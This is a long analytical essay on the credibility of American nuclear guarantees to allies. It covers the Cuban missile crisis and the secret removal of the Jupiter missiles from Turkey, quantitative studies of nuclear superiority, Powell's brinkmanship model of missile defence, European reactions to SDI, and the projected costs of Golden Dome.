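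According to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, Kennedy asked the military on 19 September about a limited first strike and whether an attack could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe. At a meeting the next day General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable. Kennedy did not comment. Lemnitzer wrote in October that more flexible plans would have to wait, so the president still had only the massive attack. Kaysen said in an interview described in Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen* (1986) that he and his collaborator, Henry Rowen, had never urged anyone to adopt their plan.

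The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 briefing to Kennedy and argued that Air Force and CIA leaders expected the American lead in missiles to be large enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. By then the Soviet Union would have several times as many missiles as in 1961, but the United States was building faster. A lead in numbers does not guarantee that an attacker will find every target, and Soviet silos and submarines were making finding them harder each year.

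### Berlin and the decision to announce the lead

In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded that the West agree by December to a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". In August East Germany built the wall. Kennedy let it stand, but he reinforced the garrison in West Berlin, called up about 150,000 reservists and began a private correspondence with Khrushchev. On 17 October Khrushchev dropped the deadline.

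Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, gave a speech in Virginia that Kennedy had read in advance. In the excerpts that Time printed as *Our Real Strength*, he said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium ones and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. Even after a surprise attack, he said, it could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could hit in a first strike. He did not claim that the United States could disarm the Soviet Union. He told his audience to judge Soviet threats of rocket attacks on the European allies by "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority".

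The speech cannot explain why Khrushchev gave up his deadline, because it came afterward. He also already knew how few missiles he had when he set the deadline, and that had not stopped him from starting the crisis. The speech did make it harder for him to bluff, and some historians think that having his weakness exposed helped persuade him to send medium-range missiles to Cuba the following year, where they could make up for his shortage of intercontinental ones.

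Gilpatric had allies in mind as well as Moscow. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he recalled travelling to Europe soon afterwards and finding his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier because he had made the figures public. He was remembering his own role 25 years later, and the talks were partly about persuading the allies to pay for more conventional forces. In the speech itself, he had explained why such forces were needed. With nothing but "the big ones", the United States might have to choose between risking general war and retreating. The speech therefore implied to allies that nuclear superiority was reassuring but would not be enough to hold Berlin. De Gaulle did not reconsider the French bomb.

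### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. Gilpatric recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he did not consider the bases a major strategic change, but expected them to complicate American dealings with NATO and over Berlin. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. On 27 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States removed its own from Turkey.

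The American missiles were Jupiters, the exposed kind that Ellsberg had warned against stationing with allies. Kennedy publicly ignored the offer and promised only not to invade Cuba. That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable, reproduced by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy saw no great difficulty in removing the missiles from Turkey as long as the president did not have to say so publicly. He told Dobrynin that the removal would take four or five months and that announcing it as a unilateral American decision would "seriously tear apart NATO".

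The American record of the same conversation is different. Robert Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, wrote that there could be "no quid pro quo", and someone crossed out by hand a sentence in which he mentioned four or five months. But Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported that on 30 October Robert Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on Turkey, on condition that nobody connected it with Cuba. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, the president was recorded lying to former president Harry Truman that he had rejected the trade. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the deal out of Robert Kennedy's diaries before publication.

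In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti count nine American officials who knew of the secret agreement to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them. Robert McNamara told the Turkish defence minister, Ilhami Sancar, that the Jupiters were obsolete and that American submarines with Polaris missiles would patrol the Mediterranean in their place. Both claims were true, and the submarines probably protected Turkey better. Sancar replied that removing the Jupiters would damage Turkish confidence and leave his country in a condition of "aloneness". To win his agreement, the Americans offered to deliver fighter-bombers earlier.

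Italy also had Jupiter missiles, and its leaders were quicker to suspect a deal. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that almost everyone he met believed the Americans and Soviets had made an agreement. The prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and McNamara about it directly, and both denied it. The Air Force dismantled the missiles in April.

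The American guarantee to Turkey stayed in place and the missiles had little military value, so Kennedy had not abandoned his ally. But although he had a nuclear advantage that no president would have again for decades, he gave up the missiles in Turkey rather than run a greater risk of war, and then deceived Turkey about the reason. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later wrote that even some of Kennedy's advisers might have thought the private assurance a betrayal. Bombing Cuba would also have been dangerous for allies. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the Soviet Union would surely respond to it "somewhere in Europe".

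### Whether a few surviving weapons are enough

Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser are among the American scholars who think that nuclear superiority is useless once the other side has a second-strike force. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle* (Loss, 2019) explains that, on this view, an attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to be certain of destroying or disabling all the other side's warheads, because a single surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage. Waltz went further and argued that even the possibility of retaliation will deter a cautious attacker. The outcome of a crisis would then depend on how much each side cares about the dispute.

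Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, accepts that crises are contests in risk-taking but thinks that how much damage each side expects also matters, as it does in the critical-risk formula. In his view, superiority therefore makes the stronger side more resolute and the weaker side less so.

The two schools differ about how leaders value deaths. Suppose the patron from the first section, whose critical risk was 1% under mutual vulnerability, feared a war that would kill 100 million of its people, and then gained the ability to cut those deaths to 10 million by striking first. If its leaders think a tenth of the deaths is a tenth as bad, *D* falls to 100 and they will accept a 10% risk. If they find 10 million deaths almost as intolerable as 100 million, *D* might fall only to 900, which would raise their critical risk to just 1.1%. Jervis's argument applies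 only if leaders think the second way and the patron cannot reliably destroy all of its adversary's weapons.

Kennedy's conduct fits the second calculation better than the first. Kaysen had offered him a chance of escaping with far fewer deaths than SIOP-62 implied, but he seems to have grown no bolder. Six of his advisers, including Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, wrote in 1982 that nuclear superiority had been insignificant in the Cuban crisis and that American conventional strength in the Caribbean had mattered more. They had good reason to play down superiority, since Ronald Reagan was then trying to restore it. Paul Nitze, another participant, had thought in 1962 that the Soviets would back down because American forces were superior, both nuclear and conventional.

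Kroenig's theory also applies to Khrushchev, who faced the destruction of his country and could not do the same to the United States. He publicly withdrew his missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a concession he had to keep secret. American superiority may have frightened him more than it encouraged Kennedy. If so, an AI lead would add less than one might expect, because the United States can already devastate Russia or China, and the lead would mainly reduce the damage they could do in return.

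Berlin offers a rough comparison, because the nuclear balance was much the same in both crises but the local balance was reversed. American ships and aircraft dominated the Caribbean, while Soviet troops surrounded West Berlin. Kennedy got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba but had to accept the Berlin Wall, which suggests that local forces and interests did much to decide both outcomes. Yet the West kept West Berlin, which its conventional forces could not have held, so Khrushchev must have feared a wider war. He might have feared it just as much if the two arsenals had been equal.

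### A partial defence and a bolder patron

After George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence system in 2002, Robert Powell applied the theory of brinkmanship to missile defence in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003). He considers a crisis between the United States and a weaker nuclear state, but his reasoning is also useful for any technology that reduces the damage a patron expects to suffer.

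Powell assumes that neither government will start a nuclear war deliberately, because it would be destroyed in return. But either can continue a confrontation that may get out of control. He defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will accept to prevail. This is close to the critical risk from the first section.

If both sides know which is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state knows its opponent will outlast it and gives way at the start. A crisis can develop when they are uncertain and each thinks it is probably the more resolute. Each may then escalate in the hope that the other will back down, and the risk rises until one does or events get out of control.

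A missile defence breaks the connection between the chance of an attack and the chance of being hit. Let *q* be the chance that the crisis ends in a nuclear attack on the United States, and *e* the chance that the defence stops it. The chance that a weapon strikes is *q* × (1 − *e*). If American resolve is *R*, the United States will stay in the crisis until

*q* = *R* / (1 − *e*).

Suppose the United States will accept a 4% chance of being attacked before it gives way, and its adversary will accept a 20% chance. Neither knows the other's limit, and both escalate until one reaches its own.

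| Chance that the defence stops an attack | Who gives way | Highest chance of an attack | Highest chance of being hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | United States | 4% | 4% |
| 50% | United States | 8% | 4% |
| 90% | Adversary | 20% | 2% |
| 99% | Adversary | 20% | 0.2% |

With the mediocre defence, the United States is no safer at its limit. Because it is better protected, it stays in the crisis longer, which doubles the chance of an attack and leaves the chance of being hit unchanged. With the better defences, the United States wins the crisis, but the chance of an attack rises to 20%.

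The risk is worse if the defence draws the United States into a crisis it would otherwise have avoided. Without a defence, it might have expected to lose and stayed out, with no chance of being hit. If a 90% defence persuades it to intervene, that chance rises from zero to as much as 2%. Powell therefore concludes that a missile defence would probably increase both the risk of an attack on the United States and the risk of a weapon getting through, unless the defence was extremely effective. This can happen even if the American government judges its defences accurately, because it takes more risks when each one is less dangerous.

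Powell treats the additional danger as a disadvantage for the United States, but for an ally it is partly a benefit, because a patron that would have stayed out now comes to its defence. That willingness to intervene makes the promise more believable and war more likely. Like the critical-risk formula, the model leaves out the ally's own losses. Powell also expects the gain in American freedom of action to be modest unless the defences are very good, so an ally could face a noticeably riskier crisis and get only a slightly firmer promise.

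### What the statistics show

Two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* tested whether nuclear advantages help in a crisis and reached opposite conclusions. CNAS (2014), a Washington research institute, named them among the most widely discussed quantitative studies in the field.

Kroenig studied twenty crises since 1945 between nuclear-armed states, from the Korean War to the standoff between India and Pakistan that began in 2001. They involved 26 pairs of opponents, and he counted each pair twice, once from each side, for 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 cases (54%), and the state with fewer did so in 4 (15%). The relationship held when he controlled for conventional power and for how states get into nuclear crises. In the abstract of a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he writes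 that superior states are more than ten times as likely to succeed. The ratio of the raw percentages is less than four, so much of the larger figure must come from the statistical model.

The sample of twenty crises is small. Entering a pair of states from both sides does not add a second independent crisis, and neither does listing Britain and France alongside the United States as opponents of the Soviet Union over Berlin. Thirteen of the crises set Washington against Moscow, so anything else that favoured the Americans in those years could be mistaken for an effect of warheads. Changing a few judgements about who won would also change the result. Khrushchev got neither a treaty nor a free city in 1961, but he did stop East Germans from leaving. Kennedy's victory in Cuba is less clear given his secret agreement to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which almost nobody knew about until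 1989.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, looked instead at about 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force a country to change what it was doing. They counted a threat as successful if the target met the demands without serious fighting. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%, and after adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no advantage in having nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a threat works best when the challenger can take what it wants by force, or can carry out the punishment without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and using them would have severe consequences for the challenger even if the target could not retaliate with its own.

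Their data have other weaknesses. Most of the targets had no nuclear weapons, and the challenger seldom threatened to use any, so many of the cases have little to do with nuclear risk. Nuclear powers may also make larger demands than other states. A country that intends to give in to a powerful neighbour may do so before anyone makes an explicit threat, in which case the data omit the neighbour's greatest successes.

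| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| A case | One side of a crisis between two nuclear powers | A demand backed by a threat of force |
| Success | The state achieves its basic goals | The target gives in without serious fighting |
| Main advantage tested | More warheads than the opponent | Having nuclear weapons |

The definitions differ so much that both results could be right. Kroenig would count it as a success when a state reaches its goals because its opponent's demand fails, even if that state demanded nothing itself. In an online exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann, Kroenig described his subject as high-stakes crises like the one over Cuba. Most of their cases are more ordinary.

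Later work has weakened the case for superiority but has not refuted it. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-examined the dispute in *Survivability Not Superiority* and, as the title indicates, emphasized whether an arsenal can survive an attack. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, Logan (2022) objected that both sides had relied on warhead counts, although governments judge the balance by many other things and are often badly informed about it. In 1961 the American estimate of Soviet launchers fell by more than half in a few months while the real number hardly changed, and how boldly a leader acts presumably depends on the estimate. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting results to differences among crises. The value of superiority varies with how much either side gains by using nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation.

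All of these tests are weaker evidence about guarantees than they seem. A guarantee succeeds when nobody attacks the ally, and most such successes leave no crisis to count. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* comes closer because it tests whether superiority makes an opponent less likely to start a crisis, and it finds little evidence that it does. In a 2014 study that looked directly at alliances, Fuhrmann and Sechser found that countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to be attacked, but that stationing the ally's nuclear weapons on their soil added no measurable protection. That would have supported McNamara's side of the argument with Sancar, though it would not have reassured Sancar.

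### An advantage the allies could not see

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, and arms control treaties recorded a rough equality. Brendan Green and Austin Long have argued that the United States nevertheless kept important advantages. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) they described how the Navy used sea-floor listening devices and attack submarines to follow Soviet missile submarines, which were supposed to be impossible to find. In the 1980s American intelligence also worked on locating mobile land-based missile launchers. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017) they used Soviet evidence to show that officials in Moscow worried about whether their forces would survive, and spent heavily on mobile missiles and better command systems.

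If they are right, mutual vulnerability was less secure than most people thought, and the Soviets knew it. It doesn't follow that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union, because tracking most of the submarines most of the time still leaves some that could fire, and no president ever ordered a strike that would have shown how many. But the work is still evidence against the idea that superpowers with second-strike forces stop caring about relative advantage.

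Allied governments drew the opposite conclusion about the balance, and they still feared decoupling, whatever the Navy could do to Soviet submarines. In a lecture in London in October 1977, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned that parity between the superpowers' long-range forces made Soviet advantages within Europe more important. Two years later NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, partly to reassure governments like his.

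Gilpatric had been able to publicise a lead in numbers because the Soviet Union could not quickly close it just by learning of it. An advantage in tracking is more fragile. If the Navy had explained to Schmidt how it followed Soviet submarines and the explanation had leaked, Soviet engineers would have known what to fix. Moscow learned something similar anyway from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold it the Navy's codes from the late 1960s until 1985. The codes probably helped Soviet commanders learn how well the Americans could track their boats. The adversary thus had better evidence of American superiority than the allies did. In 1986 the Navy published a strategy that included attacking Soviet missile submarines in a conventional war, but it kept secret the evidence that such attacks would succeed, so an ally could judge only its intention.

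## Missile shields over the United States: from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

A working missile shield would reduce the damage the United States expects from a nuclear war (*D*) without requiring it to strike first. It would also be visible, so a president could point to it when reassuring allies. Ronald Reagan proposed such a shield in 1983, and Donald Trump ordered another in 2025. European governments had worried since the late 1950s that the vulnerability of American cities made American promises doubtful, yet most of them were dismayed by Reagan's proposal.

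### The Euromissile dispute

People remember Schmidt's London lecture (1977) for its short warning about nuclear parity and Soviet advantages within Europe. The Soviet Union was introducing the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe but could not reach the United States. If one destroyed a West German city, an American president would have had to reply mainly with weapons fired from the United States or from submarines, which would have invited an attack on American cities.

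NATO adopted its response, the dual-track decision, on 12 December 1979. It would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in five European countries, and meanwhile offer to negotiate limits on such weapons with Moscow. The new missiles could reach Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders said they would answer a hit from one as if it had come from the United States itself. If they meant it, neither superpower could hope to confine a nuclear war to Europe. The many Europeans who marched against the missiles thought instead that Washington wanted to fight a nuclear war from European soil. They expected the Soviet reply to land there too, though nobody could know in advance which country Moscow would aim at.

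The first missiles arrived in November 1983. Ministers in Bonn, London and Rome had spent four years defending the deployment by telling voters that nuclear deterrence kept the peace.

### Reagan's proposal and Thatcher's reply

Eight months before the missiles arrived, Reagan said in a television address on 23 March that he wanted to escape from nuclear deterrence (*The Strategic Defence Initiative*, 1983). He asked whether the United States could learn to destroy missiles before they reached "our own soil or that of our allies", and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He promised the allies that their safety and America's were one, and that no technology would change this. Allied governments had almost no part in the decision. In *1985 Speech on the Strategic Defence Initiative*, Denzil Davies (1985), speaking for the Labour opposition, challenged the British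 defence secretary to say whether he had received any notice of the address.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was the research programme that followed. Its planners wanted several layers of defence. The first would attack a missile in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning and it has not yet released its warheads. Later layers would attack the warheads as they coasted through space among decoys, and again as they fell towards their targets. Attacking in the boost phase was the most attractive option because one hit could destroy all of a missile's warheads, but it required lasers, particle beams or small rockets in orbit.

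In *Foreword Written for a Report on the Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1984) described the initiative's aim as moving away from dependence on "the threat of nuclear retaliation". That threat was a large part of what the United States had promised allies such as West Germany.

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, raised her objections to the Strategic Defense Initiative at Camp David on 22 December 1984. According to the White House's *Cold War* (1984), the American record of the meeting, she supported the research but doubted that the system would work, because every earlier weapon had led to a countermeasure. Even if it were 95% successful, she said, more than 60 million people would die.

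Her figure shows why a shield may do less for a guarantee than its success rate suggests. The United States had about 236 million people. Even if an unopposed attack would have killed all of them, a shield that stopped 95% of the weapons would have reduced deaths only to about a quarter of that number, because the first few hundred warheads would cause most of the deaths. If *D* falls in proportion to deaths, a critical risk of 1% rises to about 4%. It would have risen to 20% if deaths had fallen twentyfold, as the number of warheads getting through did.

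Thatcher recalled in memoirs reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation that she jotted down four points while talking to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. Reagan accepted them, and Thatcher, in *Press Conference after Camp David talks*, announced them that afternoon:

1. The Western aim was to maintain balance and not to achieve superiority.
2. Because of existing treaties, any deployment would be a matter for negotiation.
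3. The overall aim was to enhance deterrence.
4. Negotiations with Moscow should seek security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides.

The first point is striking because many American strategists thought superiority was what made a guarantee believable, yet a country under the American guarantee was asking the United States to renounce superiority. The second point meant that the Americans would have to talk to Moscow before they built anything, which would give the allies time to object. Reagan conceded little in practice, since he had nothing ready to deploy.

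### A safe America and an exposed Europe

In *Cold War*, an extract from his memoirs, Reagan's secretary of state George Shultz wrote that Thatcher feared the United States might deploy a shield alone and so decouple itself from Western Europe. Decoupling could have meant that the United States withdrew from Europe, or that it stayed and let a war destroy only Europe.

The first was unlikely, at least for some years. A shield would not have replaced Europe's industry or markets, and more than 300,000 American troops were still stationed there, many with their families. European governments still took the risk seriously. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain voices Europe's qualms about US strategic defense plans* (1985) reported that they had kept their criticism quiet partly because they feared encouraging a "Fortress America" mentality.

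The second danger came from geography. A missile aimed at Bonn from East Germany or the western Soviet Union would arrive within minutes and might never climb high enough for a weapon in orbit to reach it. Europe also faced threats from aircraft and artillery. At Camp David, Shultz said that any system would defend the allies as well, and McFarlane said that it would work against cruise missiles, but neither had a design to show. West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl supported the research and told the Bundestag in April 1985 that the alliance must not have zones of unequal security.

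In a speech on 15 March 1985, the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, said the American guarantee had to be stronger from the "very inception" of the Strategic Defense Initiative as well as at the end. A shield would take decades to build and would presumably protect American cities first. For much of that time, Europe would have no protection from the shield but would still face any Soviet response to it.

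The administration reasonably answered that a protected United States would be more willing to defend Europe. The critical-risk formula supports this if the value of Europe to the United States (*V*) stays the same, and Gallois had made a similar claim about the years when American territory was out of Soviet reach. But by both Thatcher's arithmetic and Powell's model, the gain is small unless the shield is very good. A president who felt safe might also be too bold for Europe's good, so Europeans could worry about both American vulnerability and the shield meant to reduce it without contradicting themselves.

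Thatcher also warned Reagan that SDI might encourage the Soviets to strike first. A mediocre shield is most useful to the side that shoots first. A shield that can stop 50 warheads makes little difference against an attack by 2,000, but if its owner has already destroyed all but 50 of the enemy's warheads in a surprise attack, it can stop the rest. Soviet planners could not easily tell whether the Americans wanted the shield for defense or to support a first strike, and Howe hinted that the Soviets might react dangerously while it was still too weak to protect anyone.

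Few influential people in Britain or West Germany defended the project. The Spectator (1985) reported that nobody at that spring's Königswinter conference, a regular meeting of the two countries' political establishments, would seriously argue for it. The West German president, Richard von Weizsäcker, won loud applause for attacking it. Their governments still wanted contracts and influence. In December, Heseltine's *1985 Statement on the Strategic Defence Initiative* (1985) announced that Britain would join the research, and West Germany followed the next March. President François Mitterrand refused to let France join and promoted Eureka, a European programme of civilian research. When a British minister was asked in the House of Lords in May 1986 whether anyone had answered Howe's questions, the minister replied that they would "continue to need to be addressed" (Hansard, 1986).

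### If the Soviet Union built a shield too

Mikhail Gorbachev, then a senior member of the Soviet leadership, had told Thatcher a few days before Camp David that his country would respond with its own defences or, more probably, with new offensive weapons. Britain and France had particular reason to fear Soviet defences. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, as amended in 1974, limited each superpower to one site with at most 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union had put its site around Moscow, and Britain had already spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a project to get its Polaris warheads past Moscow's defences.

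Thatcher told reporters that the British force was only about 3% of the size of the Soviet Union's strategic missile force. The United States could hope to overwhelm a Soviet shield with thousands of warheads, but a country with one or two submarines at sea could not. A Soviet shield that stopped 90% of French warheads would have weakened France's threat as much as losing 90% of its force in a surprise attack, and hiding its submarines better would not have helped.

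It would have weakened the American guarantee as well. At Camp David, Shultz suggested that the superpowers might be moving from mutual assured destruction to "mutually assured defense". Suppose both built shields that cut their losses from 1,000 to 100. The American critical risk would rise from 1% to 10%, so the United States would accept ten times the risk for Europe. But its retaliation would also do only a tenth of the harm. If the Soviet Union stood to gain 20 from an attack, deterring it would take about a 17% chance of retaliation, up from 2%. Most of the gain in credibility would have disappeared, and the outcome would have depended more on tanks and infantry, in which the Soviet Union was stronger.

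This was the strongest European objection because it held even if the United States was neither selfish nor rash. It did assume that the Soviet Union could build a shield as good as the American one, although Thatcher herself thought SDI implied inherent American superiority, and the Soviet economy was already in trouble. But British and French nuclear forces were so small that even a much cruder Soviet shield could have threatened their ability to deter an attack.

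### Reykjavik

Thatcher had warned Reagan at Camp David that abolishing nuclear weapons would make conventional, biological or chemical war more likely. On 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan met Gorbachev, now the Soviet leader, at Reykjavik, and they came close to agreeing to abolish them. They discussed halving their long-range forces within five years and removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Reagan then offered to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles within ten years, and both said they were willing to give up nuclear weapons altogether. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

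None of the European allies had agreed to this. The Warsaw Pact had at least twice as many tanks as NATO by most Western counts, and NATO's strategy depended on being able to use nuclear weapons if its armies were losing. Britain was also buying American Trident missiles, and could hardly have expected to receive them if the United States was scrapping its own. Thatcher later wrote that the news felt like an earthquake beneath her feet. Kohl went to Washington that month and urged Reagan to link nuclear cuts to the balance of conventional forces.

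Thatcher returned to Camp David in November. Reagan agreed to a statement that NATO's strategy still required effective nuclear deterrence, and he confirmed that Britain would get its Tridents. The allies had recovered most of what they feared losing, but had also learned that a president could offer to give up the weapons behind his guarantee without asking them. Reagan had made the offer because he sincerely hated nuclear weapons, and his interest in Europe had not declined. SDI, which the allies had opposed for three years, had prevented the agreement.

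### What stopped the programme

Paul Nitze, who had advised presidents since the 1940s, set conditions for deploying SDI in February 1985. The system had to survive an attack on itself and be cost-effective at the margin, so that adding defences was cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome them. Otherwise the Soviet Union could just build more missiles. Howe cited the conditions with approval a few weeks later and warned of a "Maginot Line" that cheaper countermeasures could outflank. The conditions gave allies a way to oppose deployment without quarrelling with the president, because his own adviser had proposed them.

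In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, published a study of lasers and particle beams for missile defence. Its panel, which had access to secret work and included scientists from weapons laboratories, found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before it could be seriously considered. Even in the best circumstances, deciding whether such weapons could work and survive would take a decade or more of intensive research. The panel did not study rockets in orbit, which used more familiar technology and which the Pentagon was already turning to.

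Congress cut the budgets and resisted the administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty, and then the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1991 George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping an attack of up to about 200 warheads, and in 1993 Bill Clinton's defence secretary closed SDI after it had spent about $30 billion. Technical limits, cost and the end of the Cold War did far more to stop deployment than allied objections, though those objections had made it harder to justify.

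### The price of stopping one more missile

George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and deployed several dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly against North Korea. In January 2025 Trump ordered a much more ambitious system, soon known as Golden Dome, to protect the country against missiles from any adversary. According to PBS (2026), he first put the price at $175 billion and expected the system to be fully operational by January 2029. General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, now says it will cost $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

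The two figures probably describe different systems. CBO priced its own design, based on Trump's order, because the Pentagon would not share its plans. Interceptors in orbit would take about 60% of the money. Defense One (2026) reported that the total would fall to $448 billion without them, and that Guetlein had told lawmakers he would not put the interceptors into production if they proved unaffordable. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, gave a much higher estimate of $3.6 trillion.

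The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* (2026) quotes CBO's explanation of why the orbital layer is so expensive. An interceptor has to orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up to reach a missile within three to five minutes of launch. But satellites at that height circle the earth constantly and are usually too far from any given launch site to intercept a missile. CBO wanted 20 interceptors within reach at any moment, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, and found that this would take 7,800. Air resistance would bring each one down in about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over two decades, at $22 million apiece.

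The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to stop one more missile, divided by what the attacker must spend to add it. On CBO's figures, each additional missile launched from the same area at the same time would require about 3,000 more satellites over 20 years, or $66 billion. If the missile costs the attacker $200 million, which is probably more than Russia or China pays, the ratio is 330 to 1. If the United States instead fired four $100 million ground-based interceptors at each of the missile's five warheads, it would spend $2 billion, and the ratio would be 10 to 1.

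| Defence | Interceptors needed | Cost to the defender | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In orbit, at CBO's price | 3,000 | $66 billion | 330 to 1 |
| In orbit, at a tenth of CBO's price | 3,000 | $6.6 billion | 33 to 1 |
| On the ground, with no decoys to confuse them | 20 | $2 billion | 10 to 1 |

Each satellite would have to cost about $67,000, including launch, to bring the orbital system's ratio down to 1 to 1. At CBO's optimistic launch price of $500 a kilogram, $67,000 would launch about 130 kilograms and leave nothing to pay for the satellite itself. Even if AI makes interceptors cheap to manufacture, as some forecasts predict, the system may still not reach that ratio, because orbits determine how many interceptors the defender needs.

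CBO may have underestimated the number of interceptors needed. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites a 2025 American Physical Society report's estimate that stopping a single modern solid-fuel missile, which burns out faster, could require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, about twice CBO's number. Wilkins multiplies this by the 750 missiles that Russia and China may have in total and gets 1.2 million interceptors. That overstates the number needed, since the same constellation can cover missile fields in widely separated places.

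A poor cost ratio matters less if the defender is much richer than the attacker. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, say North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each. At $2 billion per incoming missile, defending against all of them would cost $40 billion, which the United States could afford and North Korea could not easily outspend. But Lamb and Grego do not expect that, in the next 15 years, the existing ground-based system will be reliable against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures, and they see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack.

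### What Golden Dome could do for a guarantee

In September 2026 Guetlein described a more modest plan than Trump's order had implied. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage will combine existing systems by 2028 to protect against an attack by a state such as North Korea or a surprise attack on American leaders. The second will add newer technology, such as directed energy, by 2035. Protecting the leaders would do little to save American cities, but it would make retaliation more certain, which is the kind of improvement Ellsberg preferred.

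Testing is at an early stage. According to a general involved, the first large trials checked software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts of the orbital interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that the command system had passed several tests, though officials have released few details. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the next instalment is uncertain, and senators responsible for the defence budget have asked for an independent cost estimate.

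Even CBO's hypothetical system would leave *D* almost unchanged in a full-scale war with Russia or China, because either country already has enough missiles to overwhelm it. Its best use in defending an ally would be against a small attack meant to frighten the United States into giving up. Lamb and Grego describe a coercive strike of a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. If Russia could not count on even one warhead getting through, it would have to choose between a much larger attack and none, and a president might find it easier to keep fighting for Estonia. CBO's orbital layer could engage only ten missiles at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* (2026) describes a further layer of three ground sites with 60 interceptors each, enough to fire four at each of 45 warheads. Together, the two layers might stop such a raid if decoys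 did not defeat them, but Russia could respond by sending 30 missiles.

Trump's order also calls for better missile defences for allies and American troops abroad, but treats them as a separate task from protecting the United States. The ground-based part of the shield would protect only the territory around it. CBO notes that the orbital part's coverage depends instead on where a missile is launched, and that the defender might have to shoot before knowing where the missile is going. An interceptor over a Russian missile field could therefore protect Paris as well as New York. It would be much less useful to Warsaw, which Russia could attack with short-range missiles that burn out quickly and stay low.

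The United States has made demands of its allies over Golden Dome. In May 2025 Trump said that Canada could join for $61 billion, or for nothing if it became an American state. In January 2026 he said the United States needed Greenland for the shield, although Greenland belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally that already let the United States operate a missile-warning radar there. A shield needs radars in the right places, which can make an ally's territory more valuable and complicates the fear that a protected guarantor will need its allies less. It can also make that territory a more tempting target, as South Korea learned when it accepted an American radar. But the United States valued Greenland and still threatened Denmark. Japan has discussed taking part in Golden Dome and is already developing an interceptor for hypersonic weapons with the United States. European governments have put more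 effort into buying their own air defences.

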